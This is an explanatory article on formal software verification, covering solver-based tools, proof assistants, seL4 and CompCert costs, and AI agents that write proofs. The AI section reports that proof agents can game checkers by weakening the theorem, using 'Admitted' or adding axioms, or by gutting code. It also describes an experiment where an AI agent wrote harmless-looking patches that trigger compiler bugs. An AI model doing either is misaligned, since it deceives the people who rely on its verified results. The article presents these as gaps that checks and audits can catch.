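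Swapping the two middle lines removes the need for separate cases, because the first write then always lowers the total by `amount` and the second always raises it by `amount`.

Programmers use the term aliasing for two names that refer to the same memory. It makes proofs about pointers laborious, since ten pointers form 45 pairs that might coincide. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this by adding an operator, `*`. The formula `P * Q` means that P is true of one part of memory and Q is true of a separate part. When the payer has enough money, the contract for `transfer` becomes:

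```
{ from holds x  *  to holds y }
transfer(from, to, amount)
{ from holds x - amount  *  to holds y + amount }
```

A single account cannot be two separate parts of memory, so a self-transfer violates this precondition. Allowing self-transfers requires a second contract. Separation logic also has a frame rule, under which anything true of memory outside the contract stays true when the code runs. So in a bank with a million accounts, nobody has to specify that a transfer leaves the other 999,998 balances unchanged.

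The Rust compiler enforces a similar separation. While one part of a program holds a reference through which it can change a value, no other part can use the value. If `transfer` takes two such references, a call that passes the same account twice does not compile. Verus, a verifier for Rust, relies on this rule, so it does not have to check whether the two references overlap. But if `transfer` takes two positions in an array, as it does here, Rust accepts equal positions and the faulty code compiles.

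### Loops

To work back through a loop, the tool needs an invariant, as Hoare's division did. Dafny's developers give the example of a loop that finds a square root, rounded down to a whole number:

```
method Root(N: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r*r <= N && N < (r+1)*(r+1)
{
  r := 0;
  while N >= (r+1)*(r+1)
    invariant r*r <= N
  { r := r+1; }
}
```

When N is 10, r goes from 0 to 3 and the loop stops, because 4 × 4 is more than 10. Dafny cannot verify this method without the invariant. To cover any number of passes at once, it forgets what it knew about r and keeps only the invariant and the fact that the loop's condition is now false. Without the invariant, r could be 100 for all Dafny knows, since 10 is less than 101 × 101. With the invariant, Dafny has three things to check:

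1. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 × 0 <= N.
2. Each pass preserves it. The loop continues only if (r+1)*(r+1) <= N, which is the invariant for the next value of r.
3. When the loop stops, the invariant and the false condition together give the postcondition.

Dafny also has to show that the loop ends. Here N − r*r gets smaller with each pass and never falls below zero.

The invariant must also be strong enough to rule out wrong answers. `r <= N` is true throughout this loop, but it would allow a final answer of 5 when N is 10.

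Dafny can often verify a program without hints. Its developers removed every invariant and other hint from 326 stand-alone GitHub programs, and Dafny still verified 243 of them. Larger systems, whose functions depend on each other, are likely to need more hints.

### What the solver does and when it gives up

Dafny turns each check into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver called Z3, which looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. One part of the solver guesses which of the basic statements in the formula are true, such as "`from` equals `to`". Other parts, which handle arithmetic or arrays, check whether the guesses are consistent. If they conflict, the solver records the conflicting combination so that it never tries it again. If it rules out every combination, no counterexample exists and the check succeeds. With the faulty `transfer`, the guess that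 `from` equals `to` leads to no conflict, so the solver has found a counterexample.

Solvers have difficulty with formulas that multiply unknown numbers or refer to every item in a collection. No method can settle all such formulas, so the tool sets a time limit. When the solver exceeds it, the engineer cannot tell from the time-out whether the specification is wrong, the code is wrong, or the solver just needs another hint. Engineers usually respond by adding assertions partway through the code to see how much the solver can prove, or by proving a difficult step separately as a lemma.

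Even a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable, can make a proof that used to succeed exceed the time limit. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people in industry and academia, reports that they value automation because it reduces the work of proving, but dislike that it takes away fine control over the proof.

### Solver-based tools and proof assistants

A proof assistant gives the engineer that control but requires more work. The engineer directs the proof, and the computer checks every step.

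| | Solver-based tools | Proof assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Dafny, Verus for Rust, SPARK for Ada, Frama-C for C | Isabelle, Rocq, Lean |
| What the engineer writes | Contracts, invariants and hints beside the code | The proof, as a series of commands |
| What a failed proof looks like | A time-out or a possible counterexample | A display of what remains to be proved |
| What has to be correct | The translation into formulas, and the solver | A small program that checks proofs |
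| Well suited to | Arithmetic, arrays and single functions | Long arguments, such as a proof about every program a compiler accepts |

F*, a language from Microsoft and its research partners, combines automated and interactive proof. It uses a solver for routine steps and lets the engineer direct the rest.

### Proof by refinement: the seL4 kernel

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification says. They used Isabelle and a method called refinement, which connects a simple description of a system to the real code through descriptions of increasing detail. seL4 had three:

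- The abstract specification states what each operation does. For example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or none.
- The executable specification states how. The scheduler searches its queues from the highest priority down and takes turns among programs of equal priority. The team wrote this version in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and translated it into Isabelle automatically.
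- The C code does the same thing fast enough for real use.

To prove that code meets its specification, the engineer first defines when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. For example, a bank's abstract specification might be a table of owners and balances, while its code keeps an array and a running total. The two match if every balance agrees and the running total equals the sum of the balances. The engineer then proves that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step that makes them match again. It follows that every run of the code that starts in a matching state corresponds to a run that the specification allows.

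Ordinary properties carry over from the specification to the code, so engineers can prove them on the specification, which is simpler. Klein and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) reports that the seL4 team needed 7.4 person-months to prove integrity, the property that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. The team estimates that proving this directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

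Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. Secrecy can be lost when code narrows the choices left open in a design, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took almost half of that time.

### What hand-written proofs have cost

seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was 200,000 lines long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. The proof did not cover all of the C, however. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines, because the team left out the code that starts the kernel. The work divided up as follows:

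| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification meets the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the executable specification | 3 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

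Invariants took 80% of the effort in the eight-year item. An invariant about a list in memory takes a lot of work to prove because the team has to show that no other operation in the kernel damages the list.

Students had already been using the kernel, and one group was adapting it to another processor. This work exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but one piece of code checked for 0.

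Klein and colleagues expected a second team using the same method to need six person-years for the proof and two for the kernel. Their 2009 comparison greatly overstated the savings over ordinary certification, because it gave the usual cost of a high security certificate as $10,000 per line of code. The 2014 paper corrected this to $1,000. By the team's own count, seL4 and its correctness proof cost $362 per line, which is cheaper by a factor of about three instead of 28. A 2016 post from the seL4 team, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, put the cost of verified software at two to three times that of ordinary software with no special assurance.

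Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified CompCert, a C compiler, in Rocq. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's developers say that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. That ratio fits the first version, from 2006, if the definitions of the programming languages count as proof. In the 42,000-line version, 14% of the lines were the compiler and 76% were proof, so the proof was between five and six times as long as the compiler.

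Leroy avoided some of the hardest proofs by checking the output of code instead of proving the code correct. One stage of a compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and it must never put two values in the same slot while the program still needs both. In CompCert, unverified code makes this choice, then a small verified checker inspects the result and stops compilation if two values conflict. Proving the checker correct is much easier than proving the same of the code that makes the choice.

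seL4's website quotes outside researchers who spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with random programs. They never found the 2011 version producing wrong code, and they found none of the kind of bug they had seen in the middle stages of every other compiler. They had found errors in earlier versions, in parts that the proof did not cover.

The most widely used verified code is cryptographic. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a library with 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly. Its developers generated this code from 107,000 lines of F* in roughly three person-years. That is 2.6 lines of F* per line of output, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4. The ratios are not quite comparable, because the F* includes the program as well as the proof, and EverCrypt built on earlier verified libraries. One of those libraries, HACL*, supplies code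 for Firefox and Python's standard library.

Cryptographic code also suits verification. An encryption algorithm has an exact mathematical definition and usually runs from start to finish without sharing data with other code. Many algorithms share the same structure, so one proof can serve several of them. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes a part of EverCrypt that accepts data in pieces. The researchers wrote and proved it once in general form, then applied it 14 times. This reduced the F* code needed per line of C from 1.11 lines to 0.51.

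### When the code changes

The seL4 team kept track of how much work it took to repair the proof after different kinds of change:

| Change | Size | Person-time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | One day to write | Two to three days |
| New operation that runs a fixed series of existing ones | One day to write | Less than a week |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About a year |
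| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months to write, 37% more code in the Haskell version | 18 months to two years |

The third row shows that the size of a code change is a poor predictor of the proof work it requires. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The new permissions were created while the kernel was handling a message and disappeared after one use. The team had to prove the old conditions in many new places, and some turned out to be false there. A bank would have the same problem if it introduced overdrafts. Only a few lines of code might change, but every proof that assumed "no balance is negative" would have to be revisited.

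Verified code can also be slower than the best unverified code. In 2014, passing a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version of seL4 and 188 in the team's fastest unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster one, but small gains in speed did not always justify another round of proof. Klein and colleagues point out that a verified kernel does not need changes to fix implementation bugs, though this holds only for the verified part and as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

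*The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that by 2022 the seL4 proofs had grown to more than a million lines and covered several types of processor. A computer rechecks them after every change to the code and identifies which parts no longer work. Repairing those parts is still difficult, and *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* calls proof maintenance a major barrier with no mature solution. Porting CompCert to another type of processor was easier, taking its developers about three weeks and changing less than 15% of the code and proofs.

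Managers would like to know in advance how much work a proof will take. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* says that people who develop proofs rely heavily on intuition and expertise. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues examined about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the statement's size, counting the definitions the statement depends on. An engineer could use this to make a rough estimate once the specification exists. But all the data came from Isabelle and from finished projects, so the rule may not apply to solver-based tools or to projects that failed.

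### Designing a system so that it can be proved

The seL4 team made the proof possible by designing the kernel for it. The kernel keeps interrupts switched off most of the time and checks for them at a few chosen points. Otherwise, an interrupt could arrive while the kernel is adding an item to a list, when one link has changed and the other has not. The invariant about the list would be false at that moment, so the team would have to prove that nothing the interrupt sets off depends on it. seL4 also runs device drivers as ordinary programs outside the kernel, so the proof does not have to cover them. The C code avoids features that are hard to reason about, including pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers.

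When a proof became difficult, the seL4 team could change the code. It made 54 changes to the C solely to help the proof, and about 250 more to the two specifications. People verifying a finished product may not be able to do this. The Verisoft XT project tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's existing software for running several operating systems on one machine. According to the seL4 team's 2014 paper, the project eventually abandoned the attempt and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised version. Besides differing in design, Hyper-V was much larger than seL4 and ran on several processors at once, which seL4's proof did not cover.

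It can be practical to verify small pieces of existing code, even when they are highly optimised. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) reports that experienced engineers at Galois verified two algorithms in Amazon's cryptographic library in about nine person-months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that three people took five months to verify curve25519-dalek, a widely used Rust library, and that an AI system later did comparable work in 11.4 hours.

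Software designed for proof need not take more work to build. The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, while another team had spent about six on a similar kernel called Pistachio. But seL4 reacts more slowly to interrupts. In 2014, the team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, though they thought about a tenth of that was achievable. Reaching it would have meant checking for interrupts at more points, and the extra invariants would have been difficult and laborious to prove.

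### Lighter guarantees

A programmer can get some of these guarantees from the language alone. If the type of `amount` excludes negative numbers, a program cannot pass −30 to `transfer`. If pounds and pence have different types, the compiler rejects code that mixes them. Once the types exist, these checks take very little work, and programmers don't have to write any proofs.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most invalid uses of memory. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in such languages. Google also reported a large fall in the number of memory errors, so a rise in other kinds of vulnerability could not alone explain the smaller share.

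For a kernel like seL4, a safer language would have replaced only part of the proof. Klein and colleagues say it could have covered some of the invariants about memory and types, but most of their effort went into invariants about the kernel's own algorithms. A memory-safe program can also still fail. When a Java program uses a null reference, for instance, it gets a controlled error instead of reading invalid memory, but the operation does not complete. The proof of seL4 shows that such errors never occur in the verified code.

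SPARK lets a team choose how much to prove about its code. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* describes five levels, based on SPARK users' experience. At the lowest level, the code only has to stay within SPARK's restricted form of Ada. The second level shows that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value. The third rules out run-time errors, so `b + amount` could never exceed the largest number the machine can store. A team that stopped there would still miss the self-transfer bug. At the fourth level, the team proves a few chosen properties, and it would find the bug if one of them was that the total stays the same. The fifth level requires a proof of the full specification.

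## Having AI models write the proofs

The seL4 team spent about half a person-day on every line of code, largely because people had to find each step of the proof. AI models can now find many of these steps. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Claude Code could complete many complex steps by itself but needed a person to manage the project. By late 2026, AI agents were writing proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long.

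### Propose, check, try again

An agent starts with a theorem that has no proof yet, such as "the repaired `transfer` leaves the total unchanged". It sends a step to the proof assistant, which either accepts the step and shows what remains to be proved, or returns an error. The agent then tries the next step or a different one, and it has finished when nothing remains. *ProofCoder* (2026) lists the four tools that one such agent, AutoRocq, can use:

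- Plan, to write an outline of the proof.
- Query, to search for existing definitions and lemmas.
- Tactic, to send Rocq a command that carries out one step.
- Rollback, to delete steps that led nowhere.

For `transfer`, the agent might plan to show that the first write lowers the total by `amount` and the second raises it by `amount`. It then needs a lemma about how the sum of an array changes when one item changes. If it cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Rocq returns an error, and the agent has to find an existing one or prove its own. With the original, faulty `transfer`, the agent could not complete the proof for a self-transfer, because it would have to show that S + `amount` equals S when `amount` is positive.

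Kleppmann calls writing proof scripts one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. But someone also has to check what else the agent changed in the file. *RAIN* (2026) describes three tricks that Rocq alone does not catch. An agent can replace the theorem with an easier one, skip the proof with a command such as `Admitted`, or add an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. A program can check for all three, for instance by comparing the theorem with the original.

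Nothing comparable protects the specification. Suppose the agent also writes the requirement and states only that a transfer must never lower the total. The faulty code raises the total in a self-transfer, so the agent can prove that the code meets this requirement, and Rocq will accept the proof. *FCP* (2026) reports a real case in which two formal versions of the requirements for a gift card contained the same misreading. AI-written code met every requirement in both versions, and proofs extended that result to every input without correcting the misreading. The proofs did expose errors in code for other tasks. For example, one version of a function that hides card numbers accepted superscript digits, which the 131,613 test calls had not included.

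### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and a formal-methods company called Theorem published a study in which Claude proved theorems about 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications, they used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, with which Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a simple instruction set. It adds sanitizer checks, so that an invalid use of memory makes the program crash.
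2. A tool combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of a single-threaded Linux process, and generates a theorem. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system replies.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

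The agent could cheat at the last step by making the program do nothing, since such a program never crashes. So the researchers penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and audited all the changes.

Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for the format, which is a stronger property. A third experiment produced an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust and verified with Verus. Its results matched those of ordinary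 Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the mismatches were known edge cases.

The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). A blog post by Keles, discussed below, gives a billion, but that would average more than four million lines per entry point, and a typical proof has about 600,000.

One of the libraries, cJSON, reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. Its proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or some 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The proofs are so long partly because they follow individual machine instructions, including those of the C library that the program uses. OpenNET gives 18,000 instructions for a typical program, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but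 generating them with AI costs money. Lim and colleagues list the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, among the things that must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

### What a fuzz harness leaves out

The cJSON library has 4,002 lines in total, and its harness calls 6.5% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. Lim and colleagues found that the average across 29 of the libraries was 22.1%. The theorems do not cover programs that use the other functions.

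Even a function that the harness does call may fail when a program uses it differently. Lim and colleagues construct an example in which a library reads a 64-byte file in pieces, and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain after the first request, but the library compares the second request with the full 64 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The no-crash theorem is true despite this bug because the harness reads only once.

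The researchers propose a different kind of harness, in which the input bytes decide which function to call next. It skips calls that the library's documentation forbids, such as reading from a closed file. An AI agent wrote these harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because their harnesses would be too large to review properly. Fuzzing the libraries with the new harnesses also found new bugs.

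Unless somebody added other checks, a broader harness would still catch only crashes, and the faulty `transfer` would pass. Many existing harnesses do have one useful extra check, that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original.

### The same method on ordinary processors

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 or ARM processors and glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the study used musl, a simpler one. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published.

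Glibc makes even a simple program complicated. It chooses among several highly optimised versions of common functions, depending on the processor. Before the program's own code starts, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One function that it calls at this stage, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and four possible jumps in musl. The version that glibc chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and the team had to reason about all of it.

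The theorem covers the whole run, including memory allocation, input and output. It specifies how every run that reaches the program's own code must end, but does not rule out a crash in glibc before then. It also assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. Both this program and the one in the Anthropic study are single-threaded, so neither method could yet rule out the bug in which two overlapping transfers create money.

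Zellic started the project in mid-September 2026 and published this proof on 30 October. That speed suggests that x86 requires more work but doesn't prevent such proofs, although proofs for a collection of real libraries would be stronger evidence.

### Proving that Signal keeps messages secure

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to properties that matter more to users. Its AlphaProof Code agents proved that code from the encrypted messaging app Signal provides the app's core cryptographic protections. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that the Lean proof extends down to machine instructions. A compiler mistake therefore cannot undermine it. The work took four weeks, according to 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026).

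Reports differ on the proof's length. Kohli and Chaudhuri give over three million lines for verifying the core protections, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for everything the study generated. The figures probably measure different things, and neither shows how much of Signal the proof covers.

The proof covers a harness that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, but not the rest of libsignal, the library that contains this code. It assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can break the underlying encryption without the key. Within these limits, the proof shows that the code uses the encryption correctly. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, warns against reading it as a proof that Signal has no bugs.

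A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify both the protocol and Signal's Rust code. It brings together Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. One of its tools, Aeneas, translates Rust into Lean, so the project's proofs would be about the source code that Signal's programmers work on.

Lean FRO (2026) also gives one of the few comparisons with human effort. A proof about Move, a language for smart contracts, took 27 working days with AI and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it.

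### Ordinary bug reports

Most programming consists of small changes to large systems, made in response to descriptions such as "the histogram is cut off at the top". In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested whether formal verification helps with this kind of work. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues from Python projects, in which an AI's repair counts as right if it passes hidden tests. They added a formal specification and a repair with a proof to each issue.

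In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib drew a frame too small for its chart. The specification requires that no point lie outside the frame and that each side touch the furthest point in its direction. The proof covers only the changed code. For each unchanged function that this code calls, the researchers wrote an axiom describing its behaviour and tested the axiom on many inputs.

They then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

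| What Claude received | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | The repair passes the hidden tests | 85.0% |
| The issue and the code | It also survives a search for inputs where it differs from the known correct repair | 58.2% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | The repair passes the hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the repair | The repair passes the hidden tests | 88.2% |
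| A correct specification and a verifier | The repair passes the hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | It passes the tests, and a matching implementation has a proof | 93.6–95.0% |

The first two rows show that the search overturned 134 of the 425 repairs that passed the tests, or nearly a third. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is the share of all 500 issues.) Some of the 134 may be acceptable, because an issue might not specify the right behaviour for unusual inputs.

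Writing and verifying its own specification did not help Claude, but receiving a correct one raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. The researchers wrote the specifications with access to the correct repair and the hidden tests, which developers lack, though they checked that the specifications did not give the repair away.

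Only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote passed an audit by other AI models. They usually described the functions they covered accurately, but 42.5% left out part of what the issue required. In the bank example, a specification might describe `transfer` correctly but omit that the repair must also stop the phone from sending a payment twice. Specifications failed the audit for 92% of the issues that Claude did not resolve and 51% of those it did. A difficult issue can make both the specification and the repair go wrong, so these figures do not show that bad specifications caused the failed repairs.

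Ma and colleagues repeated the preparation on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, and succeeded for 242 of its 266 Python tasks. In 22 of the other 24, the repair changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition can describe, mostly because it only renamed or moved code.

### Where the difficulty lies now

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream by making proofs easy to produce. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also expects verification to spread to ordinary software. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. He expected the challenge to shift to writing the specification, which he thought was far easier than writing a proof by hand.

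*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a piece of Anthropic's software, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real. But they point out that a proof checker cannot check whether the formal model matches the code, or whether the theorem expresses what people want.

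As an example of the first problem, they describe a test in which Claude had to write a TLA+ model of the code that keeps etcd's servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced the algorithm, which had little to do with etcd's own code. The TLA+ models that leading AI systems wrote in this test scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

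In an example cited for the second problem, an AI had to formalise a wrong calculation: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. This made the false statement provable, because its condition could never be met.

The 2026 results suggest that the first problem is manageable. Anthropic, Zellic and DeepMind all proved theorems about compiled programs, so they needed formal descriptions of the processor and Linux, but no AI-written model of each program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) instead had AI agents copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071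 functions had passed, about 16% of the whole, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

A formal model can also be useful before any code exists. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes engineers who began proving properties of a blockchain design in Rocq and found a flaw within a few weeks. They later proved that the finished C++ function was equivalent to their Rocq model.

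Writing good specifications remains harder than writing proofs. In SWE-Proof, the most direct test, Claude gained nothing from specifications it wrote itself. Requiring a proof as well lowered its performance only slightly, whether it wrote the specification or received one. Newer models may write better specifications than Opus 4.8. But the Anthropic and Theorem study covered so many libraries by taking its specifications from existing tests, so the proofs inherited the tests' gaps.

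Missing requirements can also leave bugs in verified software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib. According to the conclusion that jmason (2026) quotes, the fuzzing found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One allowed denial-of-service attacks in a case that no specification covered, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

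In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees with Kleppmann that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and all of the proof's assumptions. Keles also doubts that making proofs easier to produce will help equally everywhere. A database has a fairly clear definition of correct behaviour, while much of what makes a user interface good is a matter of taste.

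Proof is still an obstacle for some of the better specifications. Lim and colleagues released their 29 broader harnesses without proofs, as open challenges, even though they argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. Existing fuzz harnesses call a fixed series of functions on fresh data, while the broader ones allow any number of calls in any legal order. The agent therefore has to find an invariant that holds in every state the library can reach, and prove that each function preserves it. Invariants of this kind took most of the effort in the main seL4 proof.

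## Auditing a claim that software is verified

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its payment software is "formally verified". Keles, who wants people to drop this phrase, points out that it can mean many different things. The supplier may have proved that `transfer` preserves the total, or only that it never crashes. An auditor can find out by asking six questions:

1. Which property did somebody prove?
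2. Is the proof about a design, source code or the compiled program?
3. What does it assume about callers, the network and other surroundings?
4. What is the trusted base, meaning the tools, models and hardware that must be right for the proof to hold?
5. Who has checked the proof, and how?
6. Does it apply to the version now in use?

### Where verified systems fail

Outsiders who looked for bugs in verified systems have mostly found them just beyond the edge of the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several machines. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

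| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion repeats a condition that the program has just tested, so it can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erases its old saved data before it has safely written the new data |

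Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. One crash happened inside a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when a machine that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, and the proof did not cover memory use.

Protocols like these are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including etcd. The contrast suggests that the proofs worked, but the unverified systems were far larger and had many users to report problems, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

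Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of mistakes a failure requires. A failure in the shim layer requires only one, but a verified property can fail only if the code is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the error.

### The property behind the name

An auditor has to read the theorem itself, because people can disagree about what a property's name means. IronFleet's developers set out to prove their server linearizable, meaning roughly that requests appear to take effect one at a time. Fonseca and colleagues expected this to include carrying out each request only once. The code did so, but the specification did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable the duplicate check, the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of linearizability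 did not include this guarantee. A bank that relied on the name alone could pay twice when a customer's phone resends a request.

Deliberately breaking the code and rerunning the verifier, as in mutation testing, can expose such gaps. The researchers built a tool that disables random pieces of code. It needed an average of 18 attempts to expose this gap from one function and 8,015 from another, so a short trial that finds nothing is weak evidence that no gap exists.

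### From source code to the compiled program

A proof about source code covers the running program only if the compiler translates that code correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. CompCert, the verified compiler, did much better than the others, but one version miscompiled the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the unverified code that prepares a program for the verified stages. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part.

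Compiler bugs are still common. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the developers of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, fixed at least 124 bugs that could plausibly affect Rust programs, according to *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026). The paper studies zkVMs, which run a program and produce a cryptographic proof that it gave a certain output. Such a proof covers one run, whereas formal verification covers all of them, but both are vulnerable to a compiler that changes what the program does.

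The researchers collected 88 known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler, with a small program to trigger each. On a zkVM called SP1, 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output that the system would have certified. Existing programs were much safer. They built 13 of these with both faulty and repaired compilers, and 447 of the 552 pairs of compiled programs were identical. The other 105 pairs either had the same code or gave the same results on every input tried.

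An attacker can look for a compiler bug to exploit. The team asked an AI agent to write patches that looked like ordinary improvements and left the source code's behaviour unchanged, but triggered a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. One patch made a photo editor certify an unchanged picture as a darkened one. A reviewer could not catch this by reading the source or proving it correct, because the source was correct. An auditor could detect it by rebuilding the program with a repaired compiler and comparing the outputs of the two builds on an input that triggers the bug. A proof about the compiled program, like those from Anthropic and DeepMind, removes the need to trust the compiler.

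### Assumptions and models

Several of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network. Chapar's proof assumed that every message arrives exactly once, but the code used a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. For example, if one of the bank's servers sends another a balance of 70 and later a balance of 40, and the first message then arrives again, the second server goes back to 70.

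An auditor can test such assumptions without testing the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tools that repeat and reorder messages and cause disk errors, as well as tests of the specifications and verifiers. The tools and tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The parts that needed testing were typically only a few hundred lines.

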